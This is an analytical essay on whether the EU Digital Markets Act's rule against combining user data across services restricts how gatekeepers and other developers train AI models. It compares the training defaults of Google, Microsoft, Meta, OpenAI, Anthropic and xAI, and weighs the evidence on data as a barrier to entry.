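On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on illegal content and other risks on online platforms, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks the service creates, for instance to minors and elections. The designation does not require consent for combining data or for training.

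OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. Lawyers had argued for some time over whether a chatbot could be a search engine. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* explains that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that retrieves information, some of it from the web, and presents it in response to prompts.

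Search engines are also on the DMA's list. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) therefore say a gatekeeper designation "no longer looks far-fetched", though they expect a more demanding test.

The hardest part of the DMA's numerical test for OpenAI to meet may be the requirement that a service reach the thresholds in each of the last three financial years. The user threshold is 45 million, the same as in the Digital Services Act. A search engine easily meets the business threshold, because the DMA's annex counts the businesses whose websites are in its index. But OpenAI reported only about 41 million monthly search users in the EU for the six months to March 2025. If 2025 was the first year above 45 million, OpenAI would not pass the test as a search engine until early 2028.

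OpenAI might qualify sooner if the Commission treated ChatGPT as a virtual assistant, which the DMA defines as software that handles requests and thereby gives access to other services or controls devices. A chatbot that can open a user's inbox or calendar seems to fit. Bendinelli (2025), in *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?*, argues that ChatGPT probably already passes the user thresholds, with 800 million weekly users and a million business users. But those figures are worldwide, and the annex counts an assistant's business users as the developers who offer software through it, not the companies that buy it for their staff. As of April 2026, no company had notified the Commission of a virtual assistant that met the thresholds.

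The Commission could open a market investigation without waiting for a notification, as it did for AWS and Azure. That took a little over a year, and the Commission would have to show that ChatGPT's position is "entrenched and durable". The DMA has a lighter form of designation for companies that do not yet have such a position but foreseeably will. The Commission can impose only a short list of duties on them, and the list does not include Article 5(2). The quickest way to bring ChatGPT under the DMA would therefore leave out the rule on combining data.

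The Commission would also have to decide what to designate. Bendinelli points out that ChatGPT is different from the model behind it and from the API that sells access to that model, and that even its features might be separate services. This choice would affect what Article 5(2) restricts. If the Commission listed the whole of ChatGPT, OpenAI could go on training on all ChatGPT conversations without consent under the DMA, but would need consent to use them in Codex, its coding agent, or in another separate product. If it listed only the search function, the designation would cover a person's searches but not their ordinary conversations, although both take place in the same window. OpenAI would then probably argue that it provides the two together, which would exempt data exchanged between them from the cross-use ban.

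Designation would restrict OpenAI less than it restricts Google. OpenAI has one dominant product and a few smaller ones, so it collects most of its data in the same service where it uses that data.

### The 2026 review and the case against designation

The Commission asked for views on AI in August 2025, as part of its first review of the DMA. Many respondents wanted it to enforce the existing rules firmly, and some of them wanted this to include designating cloud services. A large number wanted new rules, such as a separate category for generative AI or a definition of search engines that explicitly includes it. A smaller group, including the gatekeepers and parties affiliated with them, advised caution because they considered the sector young and competitive.

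Respondents to the AI consultation discussed data mainly as something that competitors lack. They worried about proprietary datasets that only gatekeepers hold, and some proposed requiring gatekeepers to hand over chatbot histories or even model parameters. Others thought the problem was manageable because public datasets exist. The published summary of the consultation contains no proposal to limit what a gatekeeper may train on, even though Article 5(2) is the most obvious starting point for one.

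In its conclusions, the European Commission said it will apply the DMA's current duties to AI where they fit, and will monitor whether some AI services should be designated as virtual assistants. It will also consider a market investigation under Article 19 into adding AI as a separate category. Adding a category would require the EU's lawmakers to amend the regulation, which took 21 months from proposal to adoption. On the day of the cloud decisions, the competition commissioner Teresa Ribera said that "more investigations are on the way" under the DMA and the antitrust rules, according to The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026). In the reported remarks, she named AI and cloud services as priorities but no particular chatbot.

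The most developed argument against designation comes from *The Taxonomy Trap*, a study by the law professor Thibault Schrepel. It was commissioned by CCIA, a trade association whose members include several gatekeepers. Peters (2026) summarises the study for CCIA in *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous ‘Taxonomy Trap’*. Schrepel argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a kind of service, that the DMA already applies to it inside listed services, and that a separate category would soon be out of date. He finds no sign yet of the mature lock-in the DMA was meant to address, and would leave the matter to ordinary competition law, case by case.

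He also sees a mismatch between the DMA, which assumes that data stay within a particular service, and AI, which moves data through pretraining, fine-tuning, the running of the model and its memory of users. This is an odd description of Article 5(2), which exists because gatekeepers move data between services. But the difficulty is real, because a model is not a service, and this makes the dispute over cross-use hard to settle.

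Schrepel's strongest point is that if the DMA covered generative AI through its present categories, companies competing in the same AI market would have different duties, and one with great power in AI but no listed service would have none. This is already true of training data, where Google has a duty that OpenAI does not. That inequality could be a reason to remove the duty for everyone, but it could equally be a reason for the Commission to designate OpenAI, as supporters of a new category want.

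Schrepel's alternative is also slow. The German case against Facebook, brought under ordinary competition law, lasted eight and a half years. Schrepel could answer that a slow decision is better than a quick rule that doesn't work as intended. That is reasonable if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime, but data used for training can't easily be removed from a finished model. This is a reason to settle in advance which data a developer may use, though not necessarily through the DMA's list of services.

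The two sides disagree about the facts of lock-in. Bendinelli thinks assistants become more useful as they store more about a person, and that this could tie users to them. But he notes that the stored material is mostly plain text and easy to move, which supports Schrepel's view. Both may be right about different users, since switching is easy for someone who asks a chatbot for recipes but takes more setup for someone who has connected it to their inbox, calendar and files.

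### Google's two settings

Companies rewrite their terms often, so the dates of the following settings matter.

Since March 2024 Google has asked signed-in users in the EU whether they want to keep seven services linked: Search, YouTube, Maps, Shopping, Play, Chrome and advertising services. These are all the Google services on the Commission's list except Android. Linked services may share data with one another and with all other Google services, including those not on the list, such as the Gemini app. Users can link some of the seven and leave others separate. Google gives personalised content and advertisements as its main examples of what linking is for.

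Google controls training through settings separate from the one for linking services, such as Search Services History, which covers both Maps and Search, so linking and training look like separate questions. Suppose Marta unlinks Maps from Search in 2024 and never looks at her history setting, which stays on. Because she unlinked the two services, Google may not combine or cross-use her data from them. If Google trained one model on data from both, it would have to show that her refusal does not extend to training or that Google left her records out.

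Google can argue for the first answer because it disconnects the history from accounts before training, and the Cologne judges would not call the result a combination. If another court held that training is cross-use, Google would probably have to ask about training separately on the linking screen.

The Gemini app has its own setting. Under Google's terms of late 2025, it was on by default for adults and let the company save their chats and train on them. Google kept the chats for 18 months unless the user chose another period, and kept those that human reviewers had read for up to three years. With the setting off, Google still held new chats for up to 72 hours to run the service. Google promises business customers of its office software that it won't train general models on their content without permission.

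Training the Gemini app's model on its own chats raises no question under Article 5(2), because the app is not listed. Putting that model into Search does, because the ban on cross-use applies in both directions and a claimant could argue that Google is using Marta's chats in Search. The same issue arises when data moves out of a listed service, as with YouTube. Google confirmed in June 2025 that it trains models on some YouTube videos, and many of them show identifiable people, including people who did not upload them and never saw a consent screen.

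Google denied in November 2025 that it trains Gemini on people's emails, but Article 5(2) would not stop it from doing so for a model that runs only in unlisted services, since neither Gmail nor the Gemini app is listed. Outside Germany, where Google's 2023 commitments also cover Gmail, people depend on the GDPR, the rules on confidential communications and Google's own assurance.

### Microsoft's listed and unlisted data

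Microsoft has told users that it can train on data from Bing, MSN and conversations with Copilot, and none of these services is on the list. The DMA therefore doesn't require Microsoft to get Marta's consent before it combines her Bing searches with her Copilot conversations under her account and trains on the result. Google would need her consent to do the same with its own search engine. Both companies run search engines, but the Commission decided in 2024 that Bing was not an important gateway.

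Microsoft was more cautious in Europe than the DMA required. When it announced in August 2024 that it would train AI models on consumer data, it said it would leave out consumers in the European Economic Area until further notice, citing local privacy laws. Microsoft also promises business customers that it does not train its underlying models on their prompts and documents in the office version of Copilot.

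LinkedIn is the important exception because it is listed. On 3 November 2025, it began using EU members' profiles and public posts to train AI models that generate content such as suggested messages and profile texts. LinkedIn relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis, and members who objected had to switch the setting off. It said it did not use private messages for this training.

As long as LinkedIn's models only write text on LinkedIn, the data stay within one service and Article 5(2) does not apply. If Microsoft used the same posts for Copilot, it would face the cross-use question that Meta avoided in Cologne. A person can refuse combination and cross-use on LinkedIn's consent screen and still have the training setting on, because it was on by default. This is lawful under the DMA only if LinkedIn's models are used only on LinkedIn, or if training is not cross-use.

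Windows is also listed. An assistant built into the operating system could access what a person types or opens in many programs, which would make Windows a richer source of data than Bing. Microsoft would need consent to use such data in Copilot unless it persuaded the Commission that Copilot is part of Windows rather than a separate service.

### Chats and code at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI trains on the conversations of people with individual accounts unless they opt out. It trains on content from business and education customers, and on data sent through the API, only if the customer agrees. It does not train on temporary chats, and it deletes them after 30 days. These practices are set by company policy and contract terms, not by the DMA.

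OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on interactions with both ChatGPT and Codex, which is the kind of reuse between products that Article 5(2) of the DMA addresses. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a lawsuit and has Codex work on a company's software contributes to the same model through both. The DMA would not prevent OpenAI from also linking that person's ChatGPT and Codex data under one account before training.

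OpenAI is adding products that collect other kinds of data. When it released its web browser, Atlas, in October 2025, it said it would train on the pages people visit only if they switched this on. Browsers are one of the ten kinds of core platform service, and Article 5(2) covers browsing data from a listed browser such as Chrome. OpenAI had no such duty but chose an opt-in, perhaps because people regard their browsing as private. It could change the default later, and the GDPR would then be the main limit on it. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI has also opened ChatGPT to advertisers across Europe, which gives it a second commercial use for ChatGPT conversations besides training.

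Anthropic did not train on consumer conversations by default until 2025. In August of that year it asked users of its free and individual paid plans to choose whether it could use their chats and coding sessions. The notice showed a training switch that was already on, next to a larger button to accept the new terms. Anthropic could keep the data of users who agreed for up to five years, while the period for other users stayed at 30 days. The change covered new and resumed conversations and excluded business and government customers and the API.

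This notice would fail the test for gatekeepers because Anthropic had preset the switch. Anthropic does not have to pass that test. Under the GDPR it can claim legitimate interests instead, in which case the switch is an opt-out and presetting it is not a defect in itself. The notice did show the question to every user, unlike a setting three menus down. Whether that made up for the preset answer depends on how many people read the notice.

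The longer retention period gives a developer more chances to train on a conversation. A developer that keeps a conversation for 30 days can use it only in training runs that start soon afterwards, unless it copies the text into a dataset first. If the developer keeps it for five years, a chat from October 2025 could still be used to train a model in the autumn of 2030, many releases later.

Both companies treat business customers differently because those customers negotiate. A bank can refuse to buy a product that is trained on its documents, and it can sue if the supplier breaks the contract. An individual user can only change a setting. An employee who uses a private account for work brings the employer's data under the consumer terms.

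### X and Grok

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has the simplest way of training on a large social network without a DMA duty. In October 2024 the Commission decided not to designate X, formerly Twitter, although it met the numerical thresholds, because businesses did not depend on it enough to make it an important gateway. xAI bought X in March 2025, so the posts and the chatbot came under one owner. X had switched on a setting in July 2024 that let Grok train on users' posts unless they objected. The Irish Data Protection Commission took the company to court in August, and X agreed not to use posts that it had collected from EU users between 7 May and 1 August of that year. In April 2025 the regulator opened an inquiry into the training. All of this happened under the GDPR. A claimant who relied on Article 5(2) against X, as Verbraucherzentrale NRW did against Meta, would lose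 at the first step.

### The six developers compared

The table covers consumer data. For business customers, the usual default is no training.

| Developer | Listed services | Data that train its models | Default for users | Does Article 5(2) apply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Search, Maps, Shopping, Play, YouTube, Android, Chrome, advertising | Gemini chats, search history, some YouTube videos | Opt-out for chats and history | Yes, when data move to or from a listed service, if training counts as cross-use |
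| Microsoft | Windows, LinkedIn, and Azure (duties from June 2027) | Copilot, Bing and MSN, with EU consumers left out in 2024; LinkedIn posts | Opt-out | Only to data from or for the listed services, with the same condition |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger, advertising | Public posts, conversations with its assistant | Opt-out | Not as combination, according to the Cologne court; cross-use undecided |
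| OpenAI | None | ChatGPT and Codex | Opt-out; opt-in for pages visited in its browser (2025) | No |
| Anthropic | None | Claude chats and coding sessions | Choice with the switch preset to "on" (2025) | No |
| xAI | None | Posts on X, conversations with Grok | Opt-out | No |

Training defaults are almost the same at gatekeepers and other developers. So far, Article 5(2) has given people in the EU a choice about linked services and personalised advertising, but it has not led any of the three gatekeepers to introduce an opt-in for training. It still poses a legal risk to their use of data for training, but has not visibly changed what they do.

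### The same data without a listed service

Suppose a second company, Velden, offers the same three products as Ostrand. Velden's social network has 40 million monthly users in the EU, five million below the threshold, and the Commission has not opened an investigation. Velden links Marta's posts, emails and chatbot conversations under her account and trains one model on the linked file. Ostrand would need her consent to do this, because even the Cologne judges would call it a combination. Velden has no such duty, although its file on Marta is just as revealing.

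The GDPR still restricts Velden. If Velden relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis, combining data from three services weakens its case, since few people expect their private emails to be used with their posts to train a model. The rules on health data and confidential communications also apply, and a regulator can stop the training or fine the company.

Velden can train on the linked file using the data of everyone who has not objected, while Ostrand must first ask people and can use only the data of those who agree.

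Lawmakers intended this difference for developers below a certain size. They wanted to stop companies with very large stores of data from shutting out newcomers, and a newcomer with few users gains little from pooling their data. This argument is weaker for a developer with well over a hundred million users in the EU, and no stronger for one that owns a large social network which the Commission has found unimportant to businesses. The test for listing is based on how businesses reach their customers. It gives no direct weight to how much people reveal to a service, and they may reveal more to a chatbot than they would post anywhere.

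An acquisition can bring user data under the rule or take it out. Gatekeepers must tell the Commission about planned acquisitions in the digital sector. They had reported 55 by the end of 2025, and the vast majority of those reported that year focused on AI. If Ostrand buys a small chatbot company, the chatbot becomes one of its other services, so moving posts into it raises the cross-use question from the first day. If Velden buys the same company, it can merge the two companies' data as soon as the GDPR allows. A developer can therefore use more user data from an acquisition than a gatekeeper can while the Commission has not listed any of that developer's services.

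## Whether the reasons for the rule hold for training data

Treating Ostrand more strictly than Velden makes sense only if combining data from several services gives a large platform company an advantage that others struggle to match. Recital 36 of the DMA justifies Article 5(2) on the ground that gatekeepers accumulate data, which raises barriers for newcomers. The advantage is easy to see in advertising, where a company that knows more about a person can target advertisements better. It is less obvious what a language model gains from a second service's data.

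Torraco and Brogi (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Choice* that courts should interpret Article 5(2)(b) according to its purpose, so that a gatekeeper cannot avoid it by labelling data "de-identified". Their argument is much stronger if pooling users' posts keeps competitors out.

### How training data could keep competitors out

A chatbot with many users collects many conversations, and its developer uses them to train a better model, which attracts more users. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop that strengthens companies already ahead, but adds that cheap AI tools also make it easier for others to enter the market.

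*Computational Presumptions Applied to AI Markets* (Ribera Martínez, 2026) draws on the economists Hagiu and Wright to describe two ways the loop can work. In across-user learning, one person's data improves the service for everyone, as when Marta's questions about her knee help the model advise a stranger in Porto. In within-user learning, the service improves only for the person who uses it, as when the chatbot remembers that Marta plays the cello. Across-user learning tends to produce one winner. Within-user learning makes it harder for existing users to leave, but competitors can still attract people who have not yet chosen a chatbot.

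Training on pooled posts is across-user learning, so the reasoning in recital 36 has to hold for it. Some researchers expect that it will. *Echo* (2026), a paper on training AI agents from their users' corrections, argues that as models become alike in basic ability, developers will compete over rare, job-specific data that the web lacks, and that capturing this data becomes "the primary barrier to entry for competitors". This forecast rests on how such a training loop should work, not on a count of competitors that failed.

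Italy's competition authority applied similar reasoning when it ordered interim measures against Meta, which had reserved a WhatsApp business tool for its own AI assistant (de Streel and Monti, 2026, *DMA Regulatory Interplays*). One of its concerns was that Meta would use people's queries to improve its assistant, while competitors without those queries would enter later with a less useful product. But Meta had shut competitors out of WhatsApp altogether, which is a more direct obstacle than having less data than Meta.

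The loop's strength depends on how much a company learns from each use of its service. In a 2024 presentation, Hagiu called naturally strong data loops rare and gave Google Search, Google Maps and Spotify as examples, because people's behaviour there clearly shows what they want and the learning is automatic. Chatbots probably fall between strong and weak, because their users' behaviour can be harder to interpret than a click on the third search result, which shows a preference. Someone who closes the window after reading a chatbot's answer about knee braces may be satisfied or may have given up.

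### What more data adds to a model

Liu, Zhang and Choi tested how much a model can learn from ordinary conversations in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). They looked for feedback, such as requests for clarification, in users' follow-up messages from two collections of real chats. Using the content of that feedback, as well as whether it was positive or negative, improved the model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Developers can therefore learn something from chat logs, but having many does not guarantee a better model.

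A small amount of well-chosen data can improve a model a great deal. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI took prompts that customers had sent to the company's models, hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the results. Evaluators preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The largest training set contained about 33,000 prompts. Developers now fine-tune for many more tasks, so they probably need far more prompts, but a newcomer with a modest product could still collect tens of thousands.

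Ribera Martínez finds that data has diminishing returns in pretraining, where developers use trillions of tokens, so a company with ten times the data does not have a model ten times as good. For digital platforms generally, she cites a study by Bajari and colleagues of Amazon's sales forecasts. Forecasts for a product improved by smaller and smaller amounts as its sales history grew, and adding more products made essentially no difference. Adding a second service's data to a training set is more like adding products than lengthening a sales history. The comparison is loose, though, because language models apply what they learn about one topic to others much more readily than sales forecasting models do.

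Ribera Martínez also reports contrary findings. More capable learning systems may not have diminishing returns from additional data, and two datasets may even be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Research on search engines has found that learning more about individual users makes learning across users more efficient. The search finding supports restrictions on linked profiles better than restrictions on pooled data, since a company loses each person's history when it removes the account numbers.

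Models also go out of date as language and events change. A newcomer therefore doesn't need to match twenty years of Facebook posts, but whoever has the most users today has the best supply of fresh data. *Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) uses Google's search monopoly as a case study to argue that market power increasingly lies in control over future data and less in stored datasets.

A gatekeeper could train the same model with and without a second service's data and compare the two. Regulators would learn more from this simple experiment than from any general argument about data, but the companies able to run it do not appear to have published a result.

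### What competitors can use instead

OpenAI and Anthropic are the best evidence against recital 36. Both built leading models without owning a search engine, a social network or an operating system, while Google and Meta had years of user data. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* argues more generally that access to data does not currently keep anyone out of generative AI, because developers can get training data free or buy it. It concludes that rules adopted in advance would probably harm innovation, and that ordinary American antitrust law can deal with companies that use data to exclude others if this becomes a problem.

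Licensed data is one substitute, but it can be expensive. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about 60 million dollars a year for its content, a price that a large developer can afford more easily than a small one. A newcomer also cannot buy the prompts people recently typed into Gemini. Google has to share search data with competitors, but they may not use it to train a general-purpose model.

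Synthetic data is cheaper than collected data. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) summarises an argument by the law professors Gal and Lynskey that newcomers can use it to replace some collected data or enlarge collections that would otherwise be too small, which would weaken the lead of established companies. In PYMNTS's *Synthetic Data, Network Effects, and the Future of Competition* (2025), Ghanavi and Tucker similarly propose synthetic data as a remedy for the "cold start", a new service's lack of data before it has users. Ribera Martínez points out that models tend to collapse when developers repeatedly train them on generated text. A newcomer that mixes some synthetic examples into real text runs less risk of this, but it still does not learn what users would have asked.

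She also describes methods that reduce the need for data. Developers can use another model instead of people to judge answers. They can adapt an existing model by training a small add-on, which in one technique cuts the number of adjustable parameters 10,000-fold, or let a model look up a company's documents when it answers, without training on them.

Supporters of the rule can reply that OpenAI and Anthropic entered when AI developers were all training on much the same web text. If models have since learned most of what they can from the web, private data matters more now. The two companies have also built feedback loops from their users' conversations, and Ribera Martínez counts them as a second group with a data advantage, alongside the older platforms. It would be a concern if these advantages kept new companies out, but Article 5(2) applies only to the older platforms.

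Ribera Martínez also notes that on a leading platform for running AI models, closed models handle about 80% of the tokens and bring in over 95% of the revenue, although models with published weights cost much less. She attributes much of closed models' lead to the personal history that users would lose by switching. But customers of such a platform mostly send requests through an API, which doesn't require a model to keep any history, so trust and convenience may explain more of the lead than she suggests.

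A real advantage can also be harmless. PYMNTS's *Economists Challenge the ‘Data Equals Power’ Narrative* reports the economist De Cornière's distinction between using data to improve a service, which can intensify competition, and using it to extract more money from customers, for example by charging people different prices. Training a model on pooled posts is mostly the first kind of use. Ribera Martínez therefore concludes that Article 5(2) makes competition more equal, but at a lower level of quality for everyone. Lawmakers would answer that people lose more in the long run when nobody can challenge the leader. Who is right depends on how much quality a gatekeeper loses, which nobody outside these companies knows.

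Britain's competition regulator can impose similar restrictions but has not made them a priority. In 2025 it cited a lack of evidence that the benefits would outweigh the risks to innovation. That decision was reasonable given the evidence available, but some evidence is missing because only the companies concerned could produce it.

The argument that combining data raises barriers to entry is plausible for training data but unproven. It is strongest for linked records and for products such as search, where every use gives clear feedback, and weakest for adding a batch of old posts to trillions of tokens of web text.

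### Whether individual consent can limit the advantage

Even if the barrier is real, Article 5(2) lowers it only if enough people refuse. Zolna's economic analysis centres on this condition. He argues that the ban may apply fully, partly or not at all, depending on users' choices, and asks how many refusals it would take to change a gatekeeper's behaviour.

Suppose Ostrand's social network has 100 million users, who each write 10,000 tokens a year, or roughly 7,500 words of English. Together they write a trillion tokens a year. According to OpenAI's public summary, GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, over ten times as much. If Marta refuses to let Ostrand train the chatbot on her posts, the company loses one hundred-millionth of its users' text, too little for any test of the chatbot to detect the difference.

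The table gives the number of tokens left in the training set at several rates of agreement, for the whole network and for a small language with 400,000 users.

| Users whose posts Ostrand can use | Whole network | Small language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% (opt-out, few object) | 950 billion | 3.8 billion |
| 55% | 550 billion | 2.2 billion |
| 10% | 100 billion | 400 million |
| 1% | 10 billion | 40 million |

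The two middle rows are based on refusal rates of 45% and 90%, which come from the European Commission's figures for consent screens about purposes such as advertising. Ostrand loses nearly nine tenths of its data between the first row and the third, although no single refusal mattered.

At realistic rates of agreement, the rule mainly helps the next-largest company. Velden, with 40 million users and no duty to ask, would have 38 million contributors, which is more than Ostrand would have if fewer than 38% of its users agreed. A newcomer with two million users that trains on an opt-out basis would have 1.9 million. Ostrand would still have five times as many if 10% of its users agreed, and would fall behind only if fewer than 2% did.

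Even if only 1% of users agreed, that would be a million people, many more than Ostrand needs for a good set of fine-tuning examples. But people who discuss an illness or being fired may be the least likely to agree, and the model would then learn least from the conversations in which bad advice does the most damage.

Zolna expects the rule to change little in established markets such as social media, where the gatekeeper keeps its users whatever it does with their data. He sees more promise in newer markets that the gatekeeper does not yet dominate. He thinks the rule could work well for chatbots, provided that gatekeepers do not fund them with profits from their older products, though Article 5(2) allows this.

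The user's choice is a weak policy tool. Marta bears the whole risk that a model memorises her message, but shares any loss of quality with a hundred million people. It is sensible for her to refuse, and just as sensible to click whatever closes the window. She is not asked whether she wants more competition among AI developers, although lawmakers are relying on her answer to produce it. Zolna also notes that people who share data reveal things about those who do not, and that people who refuse may weaken a service that others depend on.

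Small changes in the design of a consent request can greatly change how many people agree. In a 2020 field experiment with 40 participants, Nouwens and colleagues varied the design of cookie requests. Removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, and putting more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but a 20-point shift on Ostrand's network would be 200 billion tokens, more than any group of activists could hope to withdraw.

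People also get tired of being asked for consent. Google has eight listed services and the draft guidelines separate three purposes, so it would have to ask 24 questions if it asked about each combination separately. Zolna warns that many people already feel overwhelmed by consent requests and stop weighing them, and that more detailed choices can make this worse. A single question for everything would be easier to answer, but the consent would no longer be specific.

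When Italy's competition authority accepted new consent screens from Google in November 2025, it checked whether they complied with the law but did not ask Google for evidence that people understood them. De Streel and Monti, writing for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, recommend that gatekeepers explain and test their consent designs, and that regulators, companies and others work towards similar screens on all platforms. They discuss consent in general rather than AI training. They also suggest that, for cooperation between gatekeepers and business users, following an approved procedure should count as compliance. Google, Amazon and Apple supported the project, as did several regulators and Google's competitors DuckDuckGo and Mozilla. The proposal to test screens is sound regardless of who funded it, and the results might not favour gatekeepers.

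Testing would make individual answers better informed but would not give any of them more effect. One alternative is a ban with no exception for consent, which Zolna says scholars discussed before lawmakers finished the DMA. It would protect privacy more reliably but take away people's freedom to decide. Another is to let people negotiate as a group, which *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes for many kinds of information, including the records of people who use language models. It argues that information is so cheap to copy that its price in a competitive market falls towards zero, so individuals have little to bargain with. An association that represented 30 million of Ostrand's users could demand something in return, since its refusal would deprive the company of 300 billion tokens. But it would be difficult to find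 an association that so many people would join.

### Scraping, small languages and abuse

The most prominent objection is that the rule rewards the wrong companies. In *The Regulation that Cried Wolf* (2025), Ribera Martínez argues that the DMA creates two classes of AI developer in Europe. Most can scrape personal data from the web using legitimate interests as their legal basis. Gatekeepers cannot use that basis when they combine data, and they cannot rely on consent instead, because it is impossible to ask everyone who ever posted on an old web forum. She objects that this distinction depends on a company's market position rather than on how risky the processing is. If gatekeepers must keep a separate dataset for each service, their models will be slower to train and less capable, and Europe may end up importing AI developed under other countries' rules.

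Her concern about separate datasets has some basis in practice. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2025 that LinkedIn's AI features used only LinkedIn's data and that it had not trained them on Europeans' personal data. Zolna, too, expects a strict reading to force a company like Meta to split its research into separate projects. He mentions a more generous reading, under which services could share data while developing a product but would have to stop at launch. That might work for ordinary software, but an AI model would still keep what it had learned from the shared data.

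The scraping objection is weaker than it looks, though, because point (b) restricts mixing web text with data from a *listed service*. A gatekeeper that leaves out its listed services' data can scrape the web on the same terms as OpenAI. If it wants to add its users' posts, the Cologne reading of "combine" still permits that without consent, subject to the unsettled question of cross-use. Only the literal reading, which no authority has endorsed, would require consent from strangers on the web. She is still right that a gatekeeper may need consent for data that an equally large company without a listed service can use without it. That is unfair, but the unfairness comes more from the list of services than from the consent requirement.

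Ribera Martínez's newer paper proposes that regulators accept techniques such as differential privacy, with a measurable privacy budget, instead of a flat ban, at least for closed models that a company runs centrally. This would protect individuals and, she argues, reduce lock-in. It would do less about data accumulation, because a gatekeeper could still learn general patterns from a hundred million people whom a newcomer cannot observe. She would accept that drawback because she doubts that learning across users is the main harm, but a regulator that takes recital 36 literally could not accept it.

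The second objection concerns Europe's languages. Wolters Kluwer's *The Regulation that Cried Wolf* recounts that Meta justified its training on Europeans' posts by saying that its models should understand the "incredible and diverse nuances and complexities" of European communities. The argument is serious in the case of languages with little text on the web, where social media may hold much of the informal writing that exists. In the table, the text available in the small language falls from 3.8 billion tokens to 400 million if 10% of users agree. If gatekeepers judged that too little, they could offer a weaker model in the EU or use another company's, two options the post mentions.

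Still, 400 million tokens is as much text as a couple of thousand novels, and a model that already knows related languages can learn a good deal from it. Ostrand could also write its request in the language concerned and explain what the data is for. Speakers who are tired of clumsy translations have a better reason to agree than most people. A translation tool within the social network can learn from every post there without needing consent under the DMA. The loss would be greatest for a general chatbot in a language whose speakers mostly ignore the request. Licensing text from broadcasters or publishers would partly make up for that loss, though the text would be more formal than what people write to their friends.

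Abuse detection is the hardest of the three. Suppose a fraudster befriends people on Ostrand's network, continues by email and uses the chatbot to write the messages. Each exchange looks ordinary on its own. A program trained on data from all three services could recognise the pattern, but the fraudster will not consent to that use, so an opt-in dataset would lack the examples the program needs.

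Ostrand can partly work around this by training a separate detector in each service and sharing findings that identify nobody, such as the address of a fake investment site. It can also combine personal data without consent where a law requires it to detect fraud. But these options do not cover every kind of abuse. A company that chooses to look for harassment across its products may have no legal duty that justifies combining the data. Lawmakers could create such a duty for specific harms and limit how long companies may keep the combined records.
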